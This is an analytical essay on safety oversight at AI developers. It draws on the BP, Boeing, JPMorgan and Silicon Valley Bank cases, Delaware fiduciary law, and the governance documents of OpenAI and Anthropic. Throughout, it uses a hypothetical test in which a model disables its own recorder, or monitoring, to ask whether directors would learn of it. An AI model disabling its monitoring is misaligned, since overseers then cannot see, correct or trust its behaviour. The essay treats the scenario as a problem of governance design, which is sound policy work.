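A flare, which burns off escaping vapour, would have been safer than an open stack. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, found that the refinery's owners had turned down several opportunities to replace the stack since 1991. In 1992 the workplace safety regulator had cited the refinery over a similar stack, then dropped the citation in a settlement. BP took over the refinery when it merged with Amoco, and in 1999 told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. It asked for another 25% cut in the 2005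 budget.

Local managers knew the plant was dangerous. The refinery's manager commissioned a staff survey, which found in January 2005 that many workers were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophic accident. The manager had also warned executives in London about the plant's history of deaths. Those executives could have paid for repairs or slowed production. They provided some extra money but did not withdraw the demand for savings.

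One reason was that the safety figures looked good. In 2004 the refinery recorded the lowest injury rate in its history, although three workers died there that year. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strained backs. Preventing an explosion depends on process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances under control through sound equipment, working alarms and careful procedures. A company can have a low injury rate and still be bad at process safety. BP's bonus scheme for the refinery made this worse by giving costs about five times as much weight as safety and measuring safety by injury rates.

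BP appointed an independent panel under the former US secretary of state James Baker after the Chemical Safety Board urged it to. In January 2007 the panel reported that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable at all five of its American refineries. BP's board, unlike Boeing's, had a committee of non-executive directors for safety and ethics, but the committee depended on what management told it. The panel also criticised BP's safety audits for relying too heavily on the company's own staff and for checking mainly whether procedures met legal requirements.

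This finding is a reason for caution about the statistical studies of debt and buyouts, which measured safety by injuries. A fall in minor failures at an AI developer could give a misleading picture of its safety in the same way.

BP promised to follow all the panel's recommendations and accepted an outside expert to monitor its progress for five years. In October 2009 the workplace safety regulator proposed a record fine of $87 million, mostly for hazards at Texas City that BP had agreed to correct after the explosion there. BP disputed the fine but paid $50.6 million the following August. By then the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working on a BP well, killing 11 people. Executives were aboard that day to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. The well was nearly six weeks behind schedule and $58 million over budget. A presidential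 commission found that BP and its contractors had made a series of decisions that saved time but increased the danger.

The disaster shows how narrowly a company can learn from an accident. Baker's panel had examined only refineries, and drilling was a separate part of BP, so the disaster does not show that the panel's advice failed where BP applied it. The commission recommended that the oil industry create its own version of INPO, and warned that a safety body needed to be separate from the industry's lobbyists. The industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but placed it within its main lobbying organisation.

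### Examiners who work inside banks

The closest parallel to an embedded evaluator at an AI developer is the resident bank examiner, a government employee who works full-time inside a large bank. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. That year some of the bank's London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on complex bets on corporate debt. Other traders called one of them the London Whale because the positions were so large.

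At the start of the year the bank's managers wanted the group to take less risk, but closing a large part of the position would have cost about $500 million. The traders enlarged the position instead, hoping to offset its risks without realising the loss. A Senate investigation in 2013 found that the traders' office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. The problem appeared much smaller after the bank adopted a new formula that roughly halved the measured risk.

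The examiners had access to the building but did not know what to ask for. JPMorgan had told them little about this portfolio. In early 2012 it stopped sending them some regular reports on the office, and they did not immediately notice. In January it told them that the new formula would sharply reduce the measured risk, but they did not investigate. They learned from newspapers in April how large the trades were. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which also had staff at JPMorgan, had concluded years earlier that the same office needed to be examined. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the examination never took place, partly because of staff turnover and competing priorities.

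Long contact with a bank may also make examiners less willing to challenge it. A 2009 review for the New York Fed by David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, described examiners who deferred to the banks and hesitated to voice doubts to their superiors. Rotating examiners would help, as it does with factory auditors, but newcomers would take even longer to find a portfolio that the bank had hardly mentioned.

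Silicon Valley Bank is a more troubling case because its supervisors had found many of the problems. The bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Protecting itself against those losses would have reduced its profits. In 2022, as rates rose, the bank removed some of its protection, and when its model showed too much risk, managers changed the model's assumptions. Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

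The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, blamed the bank's board and managers first, then criticised the Fed itself. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors did not issue a formal finding on interest rates until November 2022, and they spent months preparing an enforcement action that they never completed. Some staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. A large dedicated team took over supervision only in 2021, after the bank had already grown very quickly.

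Repairing the bank would have cost less in 2021 than in 2023, so the time supervisors spent building a stronger case raised the cost of repair. AI developers can change even faster, so an evaluator who takes seven months to document a weakness may finish after the developer has replaced the model.

### Where the arrangements differed

| Who was checking | Independence | Access | Power to stop work | Exposure to a rival's accident |
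|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing staff certifying for the FAA | Weak, since Boeing paid and ranked them | Very good | Could withhold approval; the FAA could ground aircraft | Mixed, since airlines could turn to the rival |
| INPO's reviewers | Moderate, since the industry funds INPO but outsiders inspect each plant | Very good during visits | None, though the regulator could close a plant | Strong, through regulation and shared liability |
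| BP's board committee and auditors | Good for the directors, weak for staff auditors | Directors relied on management's reports | The board could order a halt | Weak for a refinery explosion |
| Resident bank examiners | Formally strong, but at risk from long contact | Good, but they had to know what to request | Regulators could restrict the bank, usually slowly | Strong for banks, since panic can spread |

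Good access was common but did little by itself. Boeing's representatives had the best access, but they feared their employer. The examiners at JPMorgan did not work for the bank and could demand almost any document, yet they overlooked the one portfolio that mattered. The power to stop work was also less useful than the table suggests. The FAA, the nuclear regulator and the Federal Reserve all had it, but they held back at Boeing, Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank while the danger was uncertain and the cost of acting was clear. A safety framework could reduce that hesitation if the test result reaches someone with the authority to apply it.

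Banks, like nuclear operators, have a reason to press each other for safety, because one company's failure can hurt the rest. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, depositors pulled money out of other banks, and regulators later charged the industry about $16 billion for the rescue. Yet banks had no equivalent of INPO, the body through which nuclear operators inspect each other. Banks compete for the same customers and keep their trading positions secret, so they have more to lose than a nuclear operator does from letting a rival inspect them.

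AI developers resemble the banks in this respect. An accident at one developer could lead governments to restrict them all, but if the damage stayed with that company, its rivals would gain its customers. A government could strengthen the shared interest by copying the nuclear liability law, so that each developer had to help pay for a catastrophe caused by any of them. Each developer would then have a reason to look for weaknesses in the others, though it would still have reasons to hide its own.

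### The accidents that did not happen

Accident reports usually leave out successes, such as an aircraft that flew safely because an engineer won an argument about a sensor. They also make warnings look more reliable than they are. Pierson's warning about the 737 factory is famous, but nobody has counted the supervisors who asked to halt production when doing so would not have prevented an accident.

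A safety precaution that works usually gets noticed only when disaster strikes nearby. When Tohoku Electric planned its Onagawa nuclear plant in Japan, Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president, insisted on building it almost 15 metres above sea level, higher than others thought necessary. For decades this looked like excessive caution. In 2011 a tsunami about 13 metres high reached the plant, which shut down safely, while the lower Fukushima Daiichi plant down the coast suffered three meltdowns. Without the tsunami, few people outside the company would have heard of Hirai's decision.

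A fairer test would compare companies that were judged well run or badly run before anyone knew which would have an accident. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has more than four decades of plant ratings that could be used this way, but it keeps them confidential.

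## What company law lets directors do, and what it requires

Stockholders who lose money on the two-month delay can sue the directors who approved it. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law would apply, and the suit would probably fail. A suit would probably also fail if the directors had released the model on schedule and it had caused an accident.

### Why a court would accept the delay

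Delaware judges assess most board decisions under the business judgment rule. A judge will not ask whether directors chose well if they had no personal stake in the decision, informed themselves, acted in good faith and had any rational business purpose. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* describes a case in which the rule protected directors who had dismissed the head of a family business. The rule should also protect a board that dismisses a chief executive for refusing to hold back a dangerous model.

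To earn this protection for the delay, directors should read the test results, hear what two months would cost and record their reasons. If the company would bear 70% of the harm from an accident, they can say that the delay saves the company at least as much as it costs. If the company would bear only 20%, they would have to believe that the delay brings other benefits, such as customers' trust. A judge would not check whether those benefits covered the rest of the cost. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware courts confirmed that they do not question rational judgments about how helping other people eventually serves stockholders. The opinion gives charitable donations and higher wages as examples.

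The same rule protects a board that reads the same test results, decides that the flaw is minor and releases the model.

### Directors who disclaim profit

*eBay v. Newmark* also shows the limit of this freedom. The classified advertising site craigslist let people post most advertisements free and made little effort to earn more. Its two controlling stockholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, had accepted eBay as a 28.4% owner. After eBay started a competing site, they adopted a "poison pill", which deters anyone from buying a large stake by threatening to dilute it. The pill prevented eBay from selling its shares as a single block. Newmark and Buckmaster told the court that they wanted to preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

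The court cancelled the poison pill. It found that the two men's real aim was to punish eBay, and that they had not seriously tried to show how the culture made money for stockholders. It held that directors of a for-profit company could not use a poison pill to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization".

The ruling is narrower than that phrase suggests. Poison pills can keep directors in power against stockholders' wishes, so the court applied a stricter test than the business judgment rule. It did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and it pointed out that Newmark and Buckmaster could use their votes to keep the site as it was for as long as they held most of the shares.

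For an AI developer, the ruling affects how directors explain a delay more than whether they can order one. Directors are safe if they record that they hope the delay will keep customers' trust, but they risk a lawsuit if they write that it will protect the public and never benefit stockholders, even if that is the more honest explanation.

### When the company is for sale

Directors have less freedom once they decide to sell control of the company for cash, because *Revlon*, a 1986 case, then requires them to seek the best price for stockholders. If one bidder promises to finish the two-month repair and another offers $400 million more but plans to release the model at once, the directors of an ordinary corporation would normally have to take the higher offer. Hart and Zingales expect careless buyers to gain control of a company that had been careful in this way.

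Directors who have not put a company up for sale can often refuse a high bid in favour of a long-term plan. The publisher Time Inc. did this in 1989, when it rejected Paramount's offer and went ahead with its purchase of Warner. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk bid so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they distrusted him, but that reasoning is too broad as a general rule.

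Unless the company is being sold, the law rarely prevents directors from accepting a safety cost, and other pressures matter more. Stockholders can vote directors out without proving anything in court. An executive whose bonus depends on sales loses money when the company delays a product for safety, even if the delay is lawful.

### The duty to monitor

Directors' duty of oversight is the closest the law comes to requiring care. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore what they learn from it.

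The leading modern case concerns Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker. According to the stockholder who sued, tests at its factories found listeria, a dangerous bacterium, five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014, but managers did not tell the board. They did tell the directors that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. In 2015 contaminated ice cream killed three people, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers.

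In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against Blue Bell's directors that a lower court had dismissed. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, yet the board allegedly had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule that managers report on it. The directors replied that Blue Bell had followed government inspection rules. The court found this insufficient because those rules govern what managers do in the factory, not what they report to the board.

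The directors of an AI developer would be in a similar position if they had no process for learning about dangerous test results. If they had a safety committee that received quarterly reports, they would be much safer legally, even if the report omitted the test in which the model switched off its recorder. As Strine explains, the court asks whether directors tried to create a reasonable system, not whether the system worked. Judges have dismissed such claims against the directors of General Motors, where customers died, and of a bank that paid $50 million for breaking money-laundering rules. Directors usually win by pointing to a committee, regular reports or outside auditors. The duty therefore gives them a good reason to create a safety committee or hire an auditor, but a much weaker reason to make sure either is effective.

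Judge Morgan Zurn let a claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes proceed, but in August 2026 dismissed one over the door-plug blowout. By then, Boeing had created its aerospace safety committee, as Wachtell Lipton (2026) notes. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) reports that 95 pages of the door-plug complaint described routine reports to the board, including warnings about suppliers, inexperienced workers and poor quality control.

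The plaintiffs argued that so many warnings should have alarmed the directors. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), whose law firm represented Boeing, Zurn answered that this theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Her concern is reasonable, since directors who feared every report would ask for fewer. But the ruling also means a board can receive years of warnings without being liable, as long as managers appear to be dealing with them.

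Zurn also distinguished breaking the law from taking business risks, which courts leave directors to judge. Releasing a flawed model may be only a business risk where no law forbids it. California's SB 53 could change that for the largest developers, because it requires them to follow their own published safety frameworks. A director who knowingly let a release break the framework would be allowing the company to break the law. Nobody knows how a judge would treat a claim against that director. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) found in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided an oversight case about AI as of May 2026.

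### Why these suits rarely succeed

Stockholders bring an oversight claim on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than to the people it hurt. The board normally decides whether the company sues. To take over that decision, the stockholders must show that too few directors could judge the matter impartially.

In the Blue Bell case, the stockholder needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of eight directors, and the lower court counted only seven. The Supreme Court counted an eighth, a former finance chief. He owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him.

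Even then, the case took years. Blue Bell settled a related suit for $60 million in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025). The remaining claims went to trial in early 2026, 11 years after the outbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) calls this the first *Caremark* trial. It says the directors were very likely to win, although their testimony about how the company reported problems had surprised the court.

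Another claim, against former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent, survived a motion to dismiss in September 2025. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* explains that Teligent had gone bankrupt and an administrator had taken over its legal claims. The administrator did not have to persuade a judge that the board was biased, because the board no longer controlled the decision to sue.

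Delaware amended its corporate law in March 2025, making stockholders' task harder partly by limiting the company records they can inspect before suing. Under the new rules, as set out in *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (Wright, 2025), a stockholder with a proper purpose can obtain nine kinds of formal record, including board minutes and annual accounts. To see anything else, such as emails, the stockholder must usually show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

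A stockholder could still use minutes to show that a board never discussed dangerous AI models, as the Blue Bell plaintiff did in his case, but it would be harder to show that a director heard about the recorder test privately and ignored it. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) says judges may find a compelling need so often that the limit has little effect. Wright granted almost everything the stockholder asked for in *Moran*, but the company had not sent a lawyer to oppose the request, so the case is a poor guide to contested requests.

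The other change strengthens the presumption that a listed company's directors are independent if its board has classified them as independent under stock exchange rules. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld this part of the law in February 2026, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144*, report that a judge applied the presumption that June in a stockholder suit over pay. The plaintiff pointed to investments and board seats that directors shared with the company's founder, but the judge found these ties too weak to overcome the presumption. Directors of AI developers often have such ties because they come from the same small group of investors and technology companies.

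### What changes in a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors can be more open about giving up profit to protect others. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. They can vote to give up $600 million of sales to prevent $1 billion of harm to other people. If the company is being sold, they can weigh what each bidder would do with the model.

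The law does not set weights for the three interests. It treats directors as having met their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and do not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares is not by itself a conflict, so a founder with billions of dollars in stock can vote on the release. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict does not act in bad faith by failing to balance the interests. The company can therefore protect its directors from having to pay damages and can cover their legal costs.

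| What informed directors without a conflict decide | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| To delay, expecting stockholders to gain eventually | Lawful | Lawful |
| To delay, admitting that stockholders will never gain | Open to challenge | Lawful |
| To release on schedule, believing the flaw is minor | Lawful | Lawful |
| To sell to a lower bidder that promises to finish the repair | Usually a breach of duty | Probably lawful |

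The form therefore gives a board more freedom to act carefully but does little to prevent carelessness. A stockholder who objected to the release would have to argue that no sensible person could have approved it, even though rivals were releasing similar models and the company's own staff disagreed about the danger.

Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares can bring that case. If the company is listed on an exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. In a private company worth $1 trillion, a 2% stake would be worth $20 billion. Going public therefore makes the duty far easier to enforce, because a campaign group or a small pension fund might own $2 million of stock. It would normally need to have owned shares when the board made the decision, so it could not buy stock after an accident and then sue.

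The law expressly gives members of the public no right to sue directors for ignoring their interests. If the released model disabled a recorder at a hospital and a patient died, the family might sue the developer for causing the death, but they could not sue its directors for ignoring the hospital's interests when they voted.

The company must also report on its public benefit at least once every two years. The board chooses the goals and the measures, then assesses its own success. The company has to send the report only to stockholders, and no outsider has to check it. A developer could release and replace several models between reports.

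Courts have had little opportunity to test this. ABC News names the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade among the few publicly traded public benefit corporations, all of them much smaller than the AI developers. A company can also give up the status. Delaware once required two-thirds of the shares to approve this, but since 2020 approval by the board and a simple majority of the shares has normally been enough.

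### Proposals to require more

A developer can bind its directors more tightly through its charter, as OpenAI did by requiring them to consider only its mission on safety and security questions. But the people who write a charter can usually change it, so some lawyers want legislatures to act.

Fan and Nguyen would amend state company law to make every AI startup create a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors who are experts in the field. The committee would recommend safety rules to the full board, require regular audits and set up a structure for holding managers to the rules. Fan and Nguyen base it on the audit committees that American listed companies already have, which oversee the accounts and handle employees' complaints about them.

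Boards can fail to ask about technical risks, as Boeing's directors did with the software that caused the crashes. A specialist on the committee would be more likely to ask whether a model had ever interfered with its monitoring. Once the members had heard the answer, they could no longer claim ignorance, so the duty of oversight would have more force.

But the committee could only recommend the delay, because the proposal does not give it power to block a release. Its members would also owe the same duties as other directors. Fan and Nguyen describe the committee as studying AI's risks and benefits "to the corporation", and present safety as a priority that serves shareholders. Such a committee might persuade an impatient board to accept a delay that would eventually pay for itself, but it would have no more reason than the rest of the board to accept a permanent loss for the public's sake.

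It would also be difficult to keep the committee independent. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of suitable experts because, they say, everyone in that community knows everyone else. This would make candidates easier to find, but the investors whom the committee might have to disappoint would keep the list. Fan and Nguyen accept that the committee would cost startups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies the expense. A company that disagreed could reincorporate in a state without the rule, unless Congress or the stock exchanges imposed it everywhere.

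Giving the committee a veto would make it more useful for the two-month delay, but the three experts might block too many releases, because people would blame them for an accident but seldom for delaying a useful model. A veto that applied only when a release would break the company's published framework would reduce that risk, but it would also give executives a reason to write a vague framework.

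Legislatures could instead let someone outside the company enforce the balancing duty. State attorneys general already do something similar for charities. An attorney general would not need to own stock and could act for people who will never be customers. Critics usually object that a duty to balance everyone's interests is too vague to enforce, because directors can justify almost any decision by pointing to someone who gains from it. An official could also use the power for political ends. It would be simpler to require developers to publish their public benefit reports and have an outsider check them. Delaware law already lets a company impose both requirements on itself.

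German law separates executives from the board that oversees them more strictly than Delaware law, which lets a chief executive also chair the board. No executive may sit on a German company's supervisory board. Certain kinds of transaction need that board's consent, and either the company's articles or the board decides which. A German AI developer could include the release of its most capable models among them. If the supervisory board then refused consent, the executives could ask the shareholders to overrule it, which would require three-quarters of the votes cast.

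This is a stronger power than Fan and Nguyen's committee would have, but the supervisory board still depends heavily on executives for information. Volkswagen had such a board, with workers' representatives in half the seats, while it sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests.

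## What the founding documents of AI developers provide

The directors of OpenAI or Anthropic could lawfully order the two-month delay, but Delaware law would not require them to. Both companies have added their own rules about who chooses the directors and who can overrule them. These rules define each group's powers, but they don't show what anyone has done when safety was expensive.

### OpenAI's safety committee

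OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit business under its control. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a version in which the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI made its commitments in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same ones.

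On most questions, the company's directors may balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, as in any public benefit corporation. On safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director voting on the two-month delay would have to disregard the stockholders' $600 million and consider only the mission.

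Under this rule, directors could still vote to release a model without delay because it would do a great deal of good, or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. The rule stops them from treating profit as a goal, but they could still consider lost sales, since OpenAI needs revenue to pay for the research that is supposed to benefit humanity.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, has a more direct power. It can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Executives therefore could not avoid the committee's control by writing a vague safety framework and showing that the model complied with it. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the committee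 wanted two months to repair the model, it would not need to persuade the company's board.

Like BP's safety committee, the SSC can act only on what it knows. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the directors regularly receive and anything else they are sent about safety. He would still not learn of the recorder test through these channels if it never reached the directors.

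The company has also promised to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its staff, research and models, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Members of the committee could use this right to question the engineers themselves. But they would need to know which engineers to ask, a difficulty the bank examiners at JPMorgan also faced.

### What counts as safety

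The California memorandum does not define "safety and security", although the phrase determines when directors must ignore profit and when the committee can intervene. The phrase plainly covers a decision to release a model that disables its own monitoring. It is less clear whether it covers a cut to the safety team's budget, or a commitment to buy so much computing power that the company could not afford to postpone a release.

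If safety questions are defined broadly, the board would set aside stockholders' interests in much of its work. If they are defined narrowly, directors could put profit first in every earlier decision that makes the final delay harder to bear. Cohn and Wardlaw's work on debt and injuries suggests that those earlier decisions can matter a great deal. The memorandum does not name anyone to decide whether a question is about safety, so the company's directors would probably make the first judgement.

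The committee's approval right is also hard to assess from outside. It is supposed to be "consistent with current practice", and the details are in the contract between the company and the nonprofit. OpenAI must give that contract to California's attorney general but did not promise to publish it.

### Two boards with many of the same members

The nonprofit has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, so investors who disliked a delay could not simply elect a more compliant board. The nonprofit can also remove directors, but neither attorney general's text calls that power "sole", so other stockholders may have it too. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, create new shares that carry votes on directors.

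But the same people can sit on both boards. The only exceptions are that Kolter must stay off the company's board and that OpenAI promised to have at least one other nonprofit director off it within a year of the restructuring, or by late October 2026. Someone who voted to release the model as a company director could therefore help decide whether the nonprofit should remove anyone for that vote.

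An advantage of the overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings know the business, while a wholly separate board might hear about problems late. OpenAI also promised that outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer would give annual training to remind those who serve on both boards that their duties are to the mission.

The nonprofit also has money at stake. It received about 26% of the company in the restructuring, so it would bear roughly $156 million of a $600 million loss, money it could otherwise give away. It therefore has more financial interest in the company than a disinterested guardian would, but less than the Danish foundations that depend on their companies' dividends. The mission-only rule forbids the company's directors to consider stockholders' finances, including the nonprofit's, on safety questions. But a director who believed that the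 nonprofit's grants would do enormous good could regard the $156 million as part of the mission.

The nonprofit's board created the SSC's current powers by a resolution in September 2024, and a board can usually change its own resolutions. The memorandum makes this harder because OpenAI states in it that the committee will continue to have the power to halt releases, and promises to notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission or control, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense.

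The California attorney general has a right to notice but not a veto. The attorney general could, however, go to court in San Francisco over a broken promise, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Delaware attorney general also represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. An ordinary public benefit corporation has no such official to enforce its directors' duties. OpenAI has two because a charity controls it, although both are politicians who may have reasons to avoid a dispute with a large employer. The California memorandum mentions the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to the state.

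### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from early on, but considered the form insufficient. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form lets directors weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them directly accountable for doing so. The company therefore gave a trust the power to choose directors. It kept the trust when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and added a separate power for its founders.

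Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the American securities regulator before the sale, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
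| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Zinner (2026) read the final prospectus and reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four directors and the general vote elects the other three. One of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may not be able to elect a majority on its own.

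The founders' single share decides the general vote, so public stockholders could own almost all the ordinary stock, vote together and still not elect a director. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the founders' share. If a majority cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Ordinary stockholders would then elect the three directors, and the trust would keep its majority.

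These rules keep out hostile bidders, but they also make the founders' motives more important. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Those shares are about 1.4% of the company, so each founder's part of a $600 million loss would be roughly $8 million. It would be less after the donations, since Lichtenberg also reports that each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. A founder who wanted to delay could easily afford that loss, but would lose far more if a longer pause caused the share price to collapse.

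Anthropic's business partners have contractual rights but no votes. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, both in non-voting stock. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent, but that this does not show any supplier has used these rights to apply pressure. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fell due in the year after September 2026. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, so it could pay those bills and still afford a two-month delay. However, its total commitments are about $900 billion, and a pause of a year or more could leave it dependent on the same suppliers for money.

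### Who could order the delay at Anthropic

Anthropic's executives could postpone the release, and a majority of the board could order them to, but the trust could not. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) finds that the registration statement expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can give advice and choose different directors.

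If the trust's four directors all wanted the repair, they could outvote the other three. If some of the four preferred to release, the trustees could replace them, but finding someone willing to join the board and able to judge the test results might take longer than the two or three weeks left before the launch. The trust is better suited to choosing, over several years, the kind of people who will face such decisions. Directors who know that the trustees can remove them may also take more care, even if the trustees never threaten to do so.

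A vacancy can weaken the trust's majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post examining the charter in force before the offering, found that one of the trust's four seats was empty in October 2026 and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke any tie. He would have decided if the board had split three to three over the delay.

Anthropic's directors have only the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, not a mission-only rule. The company's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A director elected by the trust could lawfully decide that the $600 million outweighed the danger, a reason an OpenAI director could not give.

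### Who can overrule the trust

Before the offering, outsiders could not tell how secure the trust was. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. An older charter contained several voting thresholds, including one of 85% of the voting power, but AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* could not establish whether these were for the override that Anthropic had described.

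The later charter that loops examined had no provision letting other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes of stock. loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public.

The registration statement gives the trust the authority "generally" to elect and remove its directors, which allows for exceptions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits what Business Standard reported before the filing in *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), that the employees' stock would break ties on some corporate issues.

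If Mowshowitz is right, the power to overrule the trust has moved from investors to the company's founders and employees. Public stockholders angry about a delay would need the founders' support to overrule the trust. The employees' stock could also protect the trust, which makes it an unusual form of worker representation. If the founders wanted to override a warranted delay, the engineers who had seen the recorder switched off could refuse to support them.

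It is uncertain whether they would refuse. The Class E stock pays nothing, but many employees own other shares that lose value if the company falls behind. The criticism in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* still applies, because the founders and staff would be voting on a decision that affected their own wealth.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Executives, the company's board or the SSC | Executives or the company's board |
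| Remove a company director | The nonprofit's board, and possibly others | The trust for its four seats; in practice the founders for the other three |
| Weaken the guardian | The nonprofit's board, after notice to California's attorney general | The founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading |

OpenAI's documents give the SSC more power over this particular delay than Anthropic's trustees have, because the SSC can stop the release the same day. The independence of OpenAI's overseers is less certain, because most of the nonprofit's directors may also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the company and, according to Anthropic (2026), own none of its stock, but they can affect the release only through directors.

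### Developers controlled by a founder or managers

Other large developers have no equivalent guardian. The table includes Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, as an example from China.

| Developer | Legal position | Who controls the board | Who could delay a release against the managers' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes | Alphabet's board |
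| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who holds a majority of the votes | The board, though Zuckerberg could replace it |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX | SpaceX's board, though Musk could replace it |
| Alibaba | Ordinary company, registered in the Cayman Islands | A partnership of senior managers, which can nominate a majority of directors | The board, most of whose members the managers may have nominated |

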